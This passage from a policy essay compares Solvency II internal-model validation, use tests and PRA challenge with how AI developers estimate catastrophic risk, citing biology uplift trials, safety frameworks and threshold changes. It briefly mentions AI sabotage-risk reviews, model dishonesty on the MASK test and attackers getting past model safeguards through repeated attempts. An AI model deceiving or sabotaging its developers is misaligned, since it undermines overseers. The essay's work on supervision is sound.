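Some results suggested that AI helped. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis they chose after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

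The trial had little power to detect a moderate effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial tests one input to a risk model for biological attacks: how much AI raises a novice's chance of completing the main laboratory steps, given the equipment and materials. A developer that assumed a fivefold increase for the models of mid-2025 would have to explain why the trial found nothing close to it, while one that assumed no increase or a doubling could keep its assumption. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

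The trial also shows why validators should not rely on computer-based tests alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A developer that treated such scores as a measure of laboratory success would probably have overestimated AI's effect on the trial's main outcome.

### A test of the experts

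Unlike the earlier studies of cyberattacks, the laboratory trial let researchers compare experts' estimates with the true values. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its results in advance: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet group | AI group |
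|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A developer that had asked only virologists would have set the AI group's success rate almost eight times too high, though the error would have been on the cautious side. The differences between the three groups of forecasters are uncertain because the groups were small and this was a single trial, but specialist knowledge clearly did not guarantee a good estimate.

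### How quickly a tested input goes out of date

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It examined the DNA assembly task, where the original records implied that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right pieces of DNA. But many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, so only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method.

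Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29 who had a chance of succeeding. Some failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill were therefore at least partly due to bad advice from AI. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, and suggest that a new trial could find a larger effect.

The forecasters had expected little change. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A new trial would test both that prediction and the assumption in any risk model that still used the 2025 figures.

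Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release. Luca Righetti, who co-authored one such trial, reports in a post for the AI evaluation research organisation METR (2026) that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. It cost $1.9 million and occupied four people full-time for over a year. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the faster benchmarks that developers apply to each model in between.

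As Righetti acknowledges, this works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A developer that has published its weights cannot do this, so its supervisor should probably require the trial before release.

Faster trials test less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that Reflection, an AI developer, ran before releasing its Beam model. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or the rival model Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the trial did not test laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether the plans would work, and has begun preparing laboratory trials for more capable models.

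A supervisor could ask for this information in a table. The example below is for a scenario in which a novice uses AI to attempt a biological attack.

| Input | Evidence | AI models tested | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement only | None | The whole input |
| AI's help with a written plan | Reflection's five-hour trial | Early version of Beam, 2026 | Whether the plan works |
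| Success at the main laboratory steps | Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial | Mid-2025 models | Combining the steps, and later models |
| Access to materials and equipment | None, because the trial supplied both | None | The whole input |
| Getting past the safeguards | The developer's own tests and incident records | The model awaiting release | Methods that nobody has tried |

### Who may validate

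Under Article 241, validators must be free from the influence of the people who develop and run the model. They can be employees, in which case the insurer must consider their duties and whom they report to, or outsiders, in which case it must consider how it pays them and what other work they do for it. The insurer also decides in advance how often to validate each part of the model, what triggers an extra validation and who decides what to do about a fault. An AI developer that found a fault a few days before a planned release would benefit from having settled these questions beforehand.

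Britain's rules still require independence. The PRA (2024) sets out the same criteria for judging it and expects a senior executive, usually the chief risk officer, to attest in writing each year that the model meets the requirements or that the firm has a credible plan to correct it.

Employees who validate a risk model know the system and can see confidential evidence, but they share the company's interest in a low estimate. Outside validators may share that interest too, because they may want the company to hire them again. A validator that earns half its income from one AI developer would not be independent in practice, even if its contract guaranteed its freedom to criticise.

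Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up an internal audit function to check the company's governance, risk management and controls and report directly to the board. It could audit the AI models, the systems around them (such as security and monitoring) or the company's decision-making. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but their findings go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheaper and stay relevant longer, but can miss technical failures. For example, the credit agency Equifax had documented procedures for managing risks and incidents before its 2017 data breach, yet it failed to fix a known weakness.

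The paper compares an in-house team, an outside provider and a mixture of the two. An in-house team can work within the company's existing security, but outsiders may doubt its independence. A fully external team looks more independent but requires the company to share more sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. They also describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, up to about half of the 110 days between major releases.

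The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires the companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets each company decide who does this work.

METR, an outside organization, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its AI models. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. Insurance validation has to cover every part of a model, so a review like METR's would probably not be enough to approve a risk estimate.

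An audit alone would not be enough either, because auditors can confirm that a developer followed its procedure for consulting experts even if the experts were wrong. A supervisor would also need validators who repeat calculations and run new tests. Employees could reasonably do the frequent tests, while outsiders choose some of the inputs without notice and test them again.

### Whether tested inputs validate the tail

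A developer could validate every input it can test and still know very little about the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose it estimates that probability by multiplying the number of serious attempts per year by the probability that each succeeds. A trial might narrow the probability of success to within a factor of three. But if the number of attempts could be anywhere from one every ten years to one every 1,000 years, the estimate is still uncertain by a factor of 300.

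The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected support this objection. Before the laboratory results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards, the median was 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise only to 0.7%.

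The forecasters' disagreement about the outbreak was also far too wide for any trial of novices to resolve. The middle half of their initial estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately, the range was still about 70-fold. It narrowed after the results, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates, and closer agreement doesn't show that the estimates had become more accurate.

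The trial also tested ordinary novices, but one exceptional person or a team of experts might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run.

Tests can be useful without confirming a risk model's final number. If the model is wrong about things people can check, there is little reason to trust that number. Insurance supervisors already rely on this reasoning, since no insurer has 600 years of relevant data.

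Testing can also put an upper bound on the risk. If an attack requires a particular step, the attack can't be more likely to succeed than that step is. Suppose tests show that the step succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, and there are at most ten attempts a year. The annual risk from that route is then below 1 in 100, however easy the other steps are.

It takes about 3,000 consecutive failures to show at 95% confidence that a success rate is below 1 in 1,000. A developer could plausibly automate that many attempts at a step in a cyberattack, but laboratory trials with people are far too small. Even if none of the 77 people in the AI group had succeeded, Hong and colleagues could have concluded only that the success rate was below about 4%. In either case, the bound would apply only to attackers no more capable than those in the test.

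This reply is convincing for a limit of around 1 in 100 a year but much weaker for 1 in a million. To support the lower limit, the developer would have to multiply bounds on the probability of several steps, testing each step on attackers who had already completed the earlier ones. It would also need to bound the probability of harm through routes nobody had imagined, which it can't do by testing known steps.

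A supervisor could at least put the burden of this uncertainty on developers by requiring them to use the most pessimistic value that the experts consider plausible for any input they have not tested on their current AI model. A $1.9 million trial would then be a good investment for any developer that expected a better result.

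## The use test: whether the estimate governs decisions

An insurer's model could pass every validation test and still have no effect on what the insurer does. The use test requires the insurer to show that it runs its business with the same model it uses to calculate its capital requirement.

### Why use should keep a model accurate

A company that stakes its own money on a model's results has a reason to keep them accurate. Suppose severe storms cost an insurer €10 million a year on average, and its one-in-200 loss is €100 million (illustrative figures). If its model understates the frequency of these storms by half, the estimated average cost falls to €5 million and the estimated one-in-200 loss to perhaps €60 million. The insurer can then hold €40 million less capital, which saves €3.2 million a year if capital costs 8%. But if it also uses the model to set its prices, it charges €5 million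 a year too little, so the error costs more than it saves. If it instead set its prices with a second, accurate model, it would keep the saving and avoid the loss.

This reasoning transfers badly to AI. Underestimating the risk of a catastrophe makes it easier for a developer to release a product without causing it to charge too little for anything, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Using the estimate in release decisions therefore gives the developer a reason to want it low rather than accurate. This argument and the other applications to AI below are inferences unless a source is named.

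In other decisions, an underestimate does hurt the developer. For example, a developer that understates the chance of thieves copying its model weights will spend too little on security and may lose its most valuable asset. A supervisor should pay most attention to decisions of this kind.

### What Articles 223 to 227 require

Article 226 of the European Commission's 2015 regulation requires an insurer to meet nine conditions. The model must support the insurer's decisions, including its choice of business strategy, and the board must regularly discuss the results. Before a major decision, such as entering a new market, the insurer uses the model to estimate how the decision would change its expected profit and how much that profit could vary. It also takes the model's results into account when it sets its risk limits.

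The insurer must also act on the model's figures and its ranking of risks where relevant. For example, if storms become the largest risk after a year of rapid growth, the insurer might buy more reinsurance or stop selling storm cover in one region. The remaining conditions concern coverage of material risks, internal reporting and keeping the model up to date. If validation shows that the model no longer meets the standards, the insurer must change it as soon as possible.

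Article 224 requires results detailed enough to guide these decisions. At a minimum, the results must distinguish between lines of business, categories of risk and major business units. A single probability of catastrophe for a whole AI company would fail a similar requirement, because it would not help anyone decide whether to release a particular AI model. The developer would need separate figures for each AI model, type of harm and form of release.

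Insurers often have to make decisions before they can complete a full calculation. Article 227 therefore lets an insurer recalculate only part of its SCR and reuse earlier results for the rest, if it can show that a full calculation would not give a materially different answer. It can't do this for the SCR that it must report to the supervisor at least once a year. An AI developer that updates its models every few weeks would need a similar rule, but would find it harder to show that the other inputs had not changed, because a model that has become better at writing software may also have become better at getting round a safeguard.

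Under these articles, the model's results must support the insurer's decisions, but the insurer can still decide against them. Under Article 223, it must explain on request what it uses the model for, and why it has chosen not to use the model in some part of its governance, if that is the case.

### What directors must understand

Article 225 requires the board and senior executives to understand the model's structure, scope, general method and limitations. They must also know how much the model lowers its total risk estimate because not all risks occur at once. Executives need more detailed knowledge of the parts used in their own areas.

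The PRA expects directors to be able to explain the model's main strengths and weaknesses, the assumptions that affect the result most, and whose advice they relied on, but it does not expect them to be technical experts. One way it checks is by interviewing, individually or as a group, the non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not manage the company. These directors are supposed to challenge the executives, so they need to understand the model well enough to disagree. Executives must explain the model to them in simple terms, including when its results might get worse. Non-executives who can't follow the explanation should demand more time and support.

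The PRA also looks for evidence that the board has challenged the validation process, considered whether the model's limitations can be quantified, and tracked problems until they were fixed. It warns that a validation report full of detailed technical justification may prevent the board from challenging the assumptions that matter.

A supervisor could interview an AI developer's directors in the same way. A director who approved the malware estimate in the earlier sample record should know that it came from seven experts who had a few minutes for each puzzle. The supervisor could then ask what result would show the estimate was wrong, and what the company would do differently if the true figure were ten times higher. Interviewing directors separately would make it harder for one well-prepared colleague to answer for everyone.

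### How a firm fails the test

An insurer fails the test most clearly when it keeps one set of figures for the supervisor and another for the business. The insurer in the storm example would fail if it reported a one-in-200 loss of €60 million but assumed €100 million when setting prices.

An insurer can have good reason to use different figures for pricing and for the SCR, because prices depend mainly on the average cost of claims, while the SCR depends on the worst outcomes in a single year. But both should assume the same frequency of storms, and Article 223 requires the insurer to explain how it keeps the two calculations consistent.

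An AI developer might tell its supervisor that the annual chance of someone stealing its model weights is 1 in 1,000, while its security team plans for 1 in 50. The supervisor could discover the discrepancy by comparing the submission with the developer's security budgets, insurance applications and warnings to investors.

A firm can also fail the use test because results arrive too late. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, reports that OpenAI completed external testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The results therefore could not have influenced the decision to let employees use the model. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use, so others may have done the same or worse.

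### What AI companies' safety frameworks promise

AI developers set out how they make these decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies on catastrophic risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They derived the criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study. Two researchers first scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others checked the scores. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

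Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision found anywhere for each criterion would have scored 54%. The results most relevant to the use test were uneven:

| Part of the framework | Scores of the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| Defining a risk tolerance | All below 25%. Meta's 22% was the highest. |
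| Halting work if safeguards are inadequate | Four at 50%, the others at 25% or below |
| A procedure for deciding whether to proceed | Ten at 50% or above |
| An executive risk officer | Eight at 0%. Anthropic's 75% was the highest. |
| Oversight by a board-level risk committee | OpenAI and Naver at 90%, nine at 10% or below |

Most companies therefore had a procedure for deciding whether to proceed, but had not clearly stated how much risk would be too much. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. By contrast, the law sets a numerical risk tolerance for insurers, and the supervisor asks whether their procedures use it.

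The scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do or whether their procedures work. They also involve judgement. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check G42's score for themselves.

The frameworks have changed since, but the Future of Life Institute's experts found similar weaknesses in July 2026. Thresholds were still rarely quantitative. OpenAI's leadership could overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. The experts graded safety frameworks from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, which had not published any.

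### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's original policy tied its assessments to a decision. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

A new version dropped this unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic commits to delaying highly capable models, if necessary, when it has either clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would also strongly consider a pause in other cases.

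It argues that total risk depends on every developer. If the careful ones pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace and the careful ones lose influence. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic adds that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that many now expect its safety work not to interfere much with its business plans.

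METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted nine of 12 policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. But the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic's new policy could still pass a use test modelled on Article 226, which requires a firm to take its estimates into account but does not require it to follow them. The company must publish a report every three to six months that assesses the risks and explains whether the benefits justify them. It must also review whether earlier decisions to use certain models internally still look reasonable in light of new information. A supervisor would find this record very useful.

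The policy would not work as a numerical limit, however. Most of Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on what its competitors do, whereas an insurer has to meet its SCR regardless. Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as quantifying risk, but the policy does not list a probability among their required contents.

The board's role is also weaker than an insurance supervisor would want. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Directors who receive a report after the decision can ask for changes next time, but they have not challenged the estimate before the company acted on it.

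### xAI's limit on answers

One developer, xAI, did set numerical conditions for releasing a model. In December 2025, it required its systems to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure (xAI, 2025).

Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for numerical limits on safeguards. That seems harsh on xAI, since anyone with the questions could measure its model's answer rate, but limiting that rate does not limit harm. A model that answers 4% of restricted questions meets xAI's limit whether people ask 1,000 of them and get 40 answers or ask 100,000 and get 4,000. Someone who tried 50 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer if the attempts were independent. A trivial answer also counts the same as a decisive one. The Future of Life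 Institute noted in November 2025 that xAI had not linked either of its limits to a scenario of harm or to a specific safeguard.

It is also doubtful that the limit on dishonesty governed releases. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, quotes xAI as dismissing concerns about the MASK results of its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, because xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant. The framework made no exception for such models. If a company can set its limit aside for a particular product after the test, the limit has not constrained the release decision.

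The replacement framework of June 2026 gives no numerical limit in its section on accepting risk. xAI (2026) instead promises to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and to proceed only if the risk is "acceptable". Such an estimate would be much closer than an answer rate to what a risk threshold requires. But unless xAI states what it considers acceptable, nobody outside the company can tell whether an estimate should have stopped a release.

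### Evidence that an estimate changed a decision

To show that its risk estimate made a difference, a developer needs records of what it planned before it saw the estimate and what it did afterwards, because it could easily claim to have considered the estimate whether or not its plans changed.

| Decision | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer postponed or reduced a planned training run after the estimate rose above its internal limit. | Minutes state that managers discussed safety. |
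| Security | It moved money to the weakness that raised the estimate most, then estimated the risk again. | It had approved the spending before the estimate existed. |
| Internal use | It finished the estimate before employees received the model, and restricted what the model could do. | Testing ended after most employees already had access. |
| Release | It limited access to vetted users until better safeguards reduced the estimate. | It delayed the launch because of a software fault. |
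| Withdrawal | It removed a feature after incidents showed that an assumption was too low. | A government ordered the withdrawal. |

The last row has a real example. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. The order is not evidence of how Anthropic uses its own assessments.

The restricted release of Anthropic's Mythos is better evidence, because the company judged the model too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. But the institute explains the decision by the model's capabilities, which included finding thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, and does not mention an estimated probability of harm. The decision therefore supports the use of capability thresholds more than the use of risk estimates.

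If the estimate has never changed a decision, the supervisor should ask why. The risks may always have been far below the limit. To test this explanation, the supervisor could run an exercise that gives executives an invented estimate of five times the limit and asks them to decide whether to go ahead with a planned release. If they can't say who would stop the release, or if they immediately look for reasons to reject the number, the estimate probably does not govern their decisions.

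### The pressure to bend the number

The main objection to the use test is that once an estimate can stop a profitable release, people inside the company have a reason to change it. Researchers have found bias of this kind in the risk models of regulated financial firms. An estimate that had no effect on decisions might be less biased.

AI companies have already changed their thresholds and testing schedules in ways that are hard to judge from outside. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 omitted. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter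 interval led to rushed testing, which is plausible, but a company that merely wanted a looser rule could have given the same explanation.

Anthropic has also repeatedly revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In July 2026 it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough that overall progress did not accelerate. Anthropic argues that the threshold, which it admits has been difficult to define, should capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The change may well be right, but it makes the threshold harder to cross.

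These examples support the objection, but they all concern rules that a company could rewrite itself. An insurer can't change the 99.5% level when its result is inconvenient. If lawmakers set the limit for AI, a developer couldn't change it either, though it could still skew its risk estimate. The supervisor could make skewing the estimate harder by requiring the developer to keep every draft. If the limit was 1 in 10,000 and successive drafts put the annual risk at 1 in 4,000, 1 in 7,000 and then 1 in 10,500 as a launch approached, the supervisor would know which changes to examine.

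The pressure also depends on what happens at the limit. If an estimate of 1.1 in 10,000 blocks a release and 0.9 in 10,000 permits it, a small adjustment could be worth billions of dollars, although nobody can measure such a risk precisely enough to tell the two apart. Consequences that increase gradually would reduce the reward for adjusting the estimate. For example, an estimate above half the limit could require a second estimate by outsiders, one above the limit could restrict access to vetted users, and one at ten times the limit could stop the release. This resembles Koessler and colleagues' advice to let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, except that the developer could not ignore the result.

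If the estimate affected no decisions, the pressure would disappear, but so would most of the reason to improve it. A developer is unlikely to spend $1.9 million on a laboratory trial to correct a number it doesn't use. It would be better to require developers to use the same estimates in decisions that create opposing incentives. If a low estimate of the risk of theft helped to justify a release but also reduced the security budget, the head of security would have a reason to object to it.

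## How the supervisor challenges the estimate

When a company profits from a low estimate, somebody outside it has to question the figure. The PRA did this for 19 insurers in 2015, when it reviewed the first internal models under Solvency II. It compared insurers' assumptions with one another and with its own calculations, and sometimes revised those calculations after hearing an insurer's reasons. (The applications to AI below are inferences unless a source is named.)

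### The 2015 review

On 5 December 2015, the Prudential Regulation Authority announced in *Solvency II internal model approvals* (2015) that it had approved 19 insurers' full or partial internal models. The insurers ranged from Aviva and the Lloyd's insurance market to British Gas Insurance and the farmers' insurer NFU Mutual. Nine of the 19 were life insurance groups, according to the Bank of England's *The new Solvency 2 landscape*.

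Out-Law's *PRA approves 19 UK insurers' Solvency II 'internal models'* noted that the PRA did not say whether it had rejected any applications or firms had withdrawn any. But Woods wrote in January 2016 that a significant number of firms had decided, after 18 months of discussions with the PRA, to spend more time on their models. Firms with weak models may therefore have dropped out before any formal refusal, so the list of approvals doesn't show how strict the review was.

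Woods also explains in his letter that the law left the capital figure to the insurer, which he describes as a major change from the previous British regime. But to judge whether a model met the one-in-200 standard, the PRA needed its own view of how bad a one-in-200 year would be. Woods accepted that reasonable, well-informed people would disagree about this, and wrote that the PRA should not claim "a monopoly of wisdom".

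### What the yardsticks were for

The PRA formed its own view of each risk by calculating benchmarks it called quantitative indicators. These covered longevity, credit risk and the links between risks, mainly for life insurers. The PRA used them to identify weak assumptions, to decide where its reviewers should look first, and as one of many inputs to its decision on the model. It expressed some as ranges because more than one judgement could be reasonable.

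Suppose the PRA thinks that an insurer's bonds would lose between 12% and 18% of their value in a one-in-200 year, and the insurer's model gives 9% (illustrative figures). Reviewers would examine the assumptions behind the 9%. They might find that the insurer had used data on the wrong kind of bond, or that its bonds were unusually safe. A result of 15% could also be too low, because the right figure might be 20% if the insurer's bonds were unusually risky. The PRA warned in its March 2015 letter that an assumption could look strong against the indicator and still be too weak for a particular firm.

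Approval depended on whether the whole model met the legal tests, so no single indicator decided it. A poor result led to a closer review. The PRA said it would probably reject the model if the insurer had also explained its assumption badly and not validated it convincingly. If the result was good and the insurer's governance, validation and documentation were sound, the PRA could review that assumption in less detail.

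The PRA explained how it had built its main indicators but kept their exact values secret. It feared that insurers who knew the values would move towards the same assumptions. A single mistake could then weaken many insurers at once and threaten financial stability.

Keeping the benchmarks secret may not have prevented herding. In *Review of Solvency II*, Rae reports for a working party of actuaries that benchmarking arguably encourages it. An insurer that wants approval may choose a figure near its competitors' average, if it can find that out, instead of the one its own experts consider right.

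### Three disputes about bonds

The best-documented challenges concern corporate bonds, which life insurers hold in large amounts. A bond's credit spread is the extra interest it pays over a risk-free investment. When investors worry about defaults, spreads widen and bond prices fall, so an insurer has to estimate how far spreads could widen in a one-in-200 year.

Many insurers gave substantial weight to US data from many decades ago. The PRA relied mainly on sterling bonds over roughly the previous two decades, because these were closer to what British insurers owned. After the PRA objected, firms reassessed their approach. But 20 years of data can't establish the size of a one-in-200 loss, so the PRA also used judgement. For example, spreads on banks' and other financial companies' bonds had widened sharply in 2008–2009, and the PRA assumed that the same could happen to another industry.

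Some insurers assumed that spreads would widen equally for bonds of every length. The PRA's analysis of past data suggested that spreads on shorter bonds widen more. As a rough rule, a bond's price falls by the rise in its spread multiplied by the years it has left. In another illustrative example, if every spread rises by 2 percentage points, a three-year bond loses about 6% and a 15-year bond about 30%. If the spread instead rises by 3 points for the short bond and 1.5 for the long one, the losses are about 9% and 22.5%. A single figure for all bonds would therefore understate the risk for an insurer with mostly shorter bonds and overstate it for one with mostly longer bonds. Woods reports that firms generally came to accept that they needed to distinguish between bonds by length.

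The hardest dispute was over the matching adjustment. An insurer that holds bonds to match its annuity payments may add this adjustment to the interest rate it uses to value those annuities, which makes its liabilities smaller. The adjustment is the part of the bonds' spread that does not compensate for the risk of defaults and downgrades. In a crisis, wider spreads reduce the value of the bonds, but they may also increase the adjustment and so reduce the liabilities.

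The insurer's loss then depends on how much of the increase in spreads it counts towards the adjustment. Suppose its bonds lose £100 million, and its liabilities would fall by the same amount if it counted the whole increase. Its net loss is £20 million if it counts 80% of the increase and £50 million if it counts 50%.

Several insurers made this division by mechanically applying the method EIOPA had prescribed for valuing liabilities in ordinary conditions. The PRA objected that default rates might not return to their long-term average straight after a one-in-200 shock, and that nobody could know whether EIOPA would keep its method in a crisis. It also found this reliance on official figures hard to reconcile with the use test. A firm can predict those figures without studying the risk of its own bonds.

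Firms responded by calculating the figure in several ways and using the most cautious result. Many also assumed that bad conditions would last for several years. Woods saw "significant improvements", though here the supervisor was judging its own work.

An AI developer could make the same mistake if it took the number of likely attackers from a government threat assessment written before its AI model existed. The source would be official, but the developer would be applying it to conditions it did not cover.

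### Where the PRA gave way

Some insurers persuaded the PRA that a figure outside its range was right for their particular risks. In other cases the PRA changed the indicator, because the review had shown a better way to reflect the data. According to the Bank of England's *Insurance supervision at the PRA* (2017), the PRA also approved models whose credit components did not meet its indicators, once firms had assured it that they addressed the risks in other ways. These cases are good evidence that the PRA did not treat its ranges as undisclosed requirements for approval.

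*Risk.net* reported in *PRA internal model demands excessive, say insurers* that insurers increasingly considered the PRA's internal model requirements unreasonable. Rae mentions anecdotal accounts of supervisors influencing the level of assumptions, which could put the actuaries who sign them off in a difficult position. But the working party found no clear evidence that the PRA had acted against the spirit of the directive. Woods wrote that the PRA had not aimed to use the new regime to raise capital requirements in any area.

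These accounts are compatible, because a firm with a deadline may find it quicker to change a number than to defend it, even if the supervisor has only asked a question. An AI developer with a launch date would be in the same position. A change made only to end the argument would teach nobody anything about the risk, even if it raised the estimate. The supervisor should therefore record each challenge and the evidence that resolved it, and treat the challenge as unresolved if the developer changes the estimate without giving new evidence or reasons.

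Under its current rules, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) keeps the three uses of the indicators and still rejects treating them as a mechanical pass-or-fail test. The PRA now also uses them to help decide whether to attach safeguards to an approval.

### Which risks allow a yardstick

The PRA used indicators only where a risk was similar enough across firms. That is more common in life insurance than in general insurance, where exposures vary more. For longevity risk, the indicator covered future changes in death rates but not current rates, because current rates depend heavily on who an insurer's customers are.

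A supervisor could divide the inputs to an AI risk estimate in the same way. The number of groups planning a certain kind of attack, their persistence and the damage they could do are facts about the world, so developers considering the same scenario should give similar answers, and the supervisor can set a common range. The strength of safeguards depends on each developer's product, so a common range would be misleading and the supervisor should ask for test results instead.

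### Why agreement between peers is weak evidence

Rule (2019), who then ran insurance supervision at the PRA, writes in *Model use and misuse* that Britain's 24 approved models gave the PRA "the advantage of peer comparison". Rule reports that the PRA used either other insurers' models or its own view of the risk to challenge weak assumptions.

The supervisor needed its own view because comparing firms only shows how they differ. Suppose a one-in-200 year would really cut the value of a certain bond portfolio by 20%. If nine insurers estimate between 11% and 13% and a tenth estimates 19%, the tenth looks like an outlier, even though only its estimate is nearly right. The nine may agree because they used the same data or hired the same consultants. Woods therefore warned that a firm had not necessarily met the standard just because its assumptions matched those of its peers.

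Besides comparing insurers with each other, the PRA had its own list of changes it wanted them to make. For example, it asked life insurers to allow for negative interest rates. If no insurer had modelled them, comparing insurers would not have revealed the omission.

### An AI version

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* proposes that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. A supervisor that followed the PRA's example would also question the models' inputs.

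The supervisor would first need common reference scenarios, since estimates for different scenarios can't be compared. Each scenario would specify the type of attacker, their resources, the target, the harm, the period and the date of the baseline. Every developer would then run its own risk model on the same scenarios and submit its inputs along with its estimates.

At least one scenario should involve no AI. Developers' products can't affect their answers to it, so any differences between those answers must come from their risk models. Known facts can also rule out some answers. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. A risk model that predicts several major attacks a year without AI must be wrong.

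The supervisor would also need a rough risk model of its own, with a range for each input that developers share, but it need not be more accurate than theirs. The PRA found that building indicators forced it to identify the critical assumptions, which it could then look for in insurers' models. An AI supervisor should consult different experts from the ones developers use, and could borrow the PRA's reasoning about bonds from 2008–2009. For example, if AI had already tripled the success rate of one kind of cyberattack, the supervisor could ask why a developer assumed almost no effect on a similar kind.

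Finally, the supervisor would compare the estimates input by input. Murray and colleagues argue that the source of a disagreement is easier to find when experts use numbers instead of words. Two experts can both write that AI helps attackers "significantly" when one means 20% and the other means tenfold.

### Tracing a hundredfold gap

Suppose two developers with equally capable AI models assess the same scenario, a cyberattack on a power grid that kills at least 1,000 people. Developer A puts the annual probability at 1 in 1,000 and developer B at 1 in 100,000. The supervisor asks both for their inputs. (All the figures are illustrative.)

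| Input | Developer A | Developer B | Supervisor's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously attempt the attack each year | 2 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Chance that a group gets past the AI model's safeguards | 50% | 0.5% | None, because it depends on the product |
| Chance that the attack then succeeds | 2% | 1% | 0.5% to 3% |
| Chance that a successful attack kills at least 1,000 people | 5% | 5% | 2% to 10% |
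| Annual probability (product of the inputs) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | None |

The first and third inputs each differ by a factor of two, but in opposite directions, so they cancel out and the whole gap between the two estimates comes from the safeguards. B's safeguards might be 100 times better, so the supervisor asks how each developer arrived at its figure.

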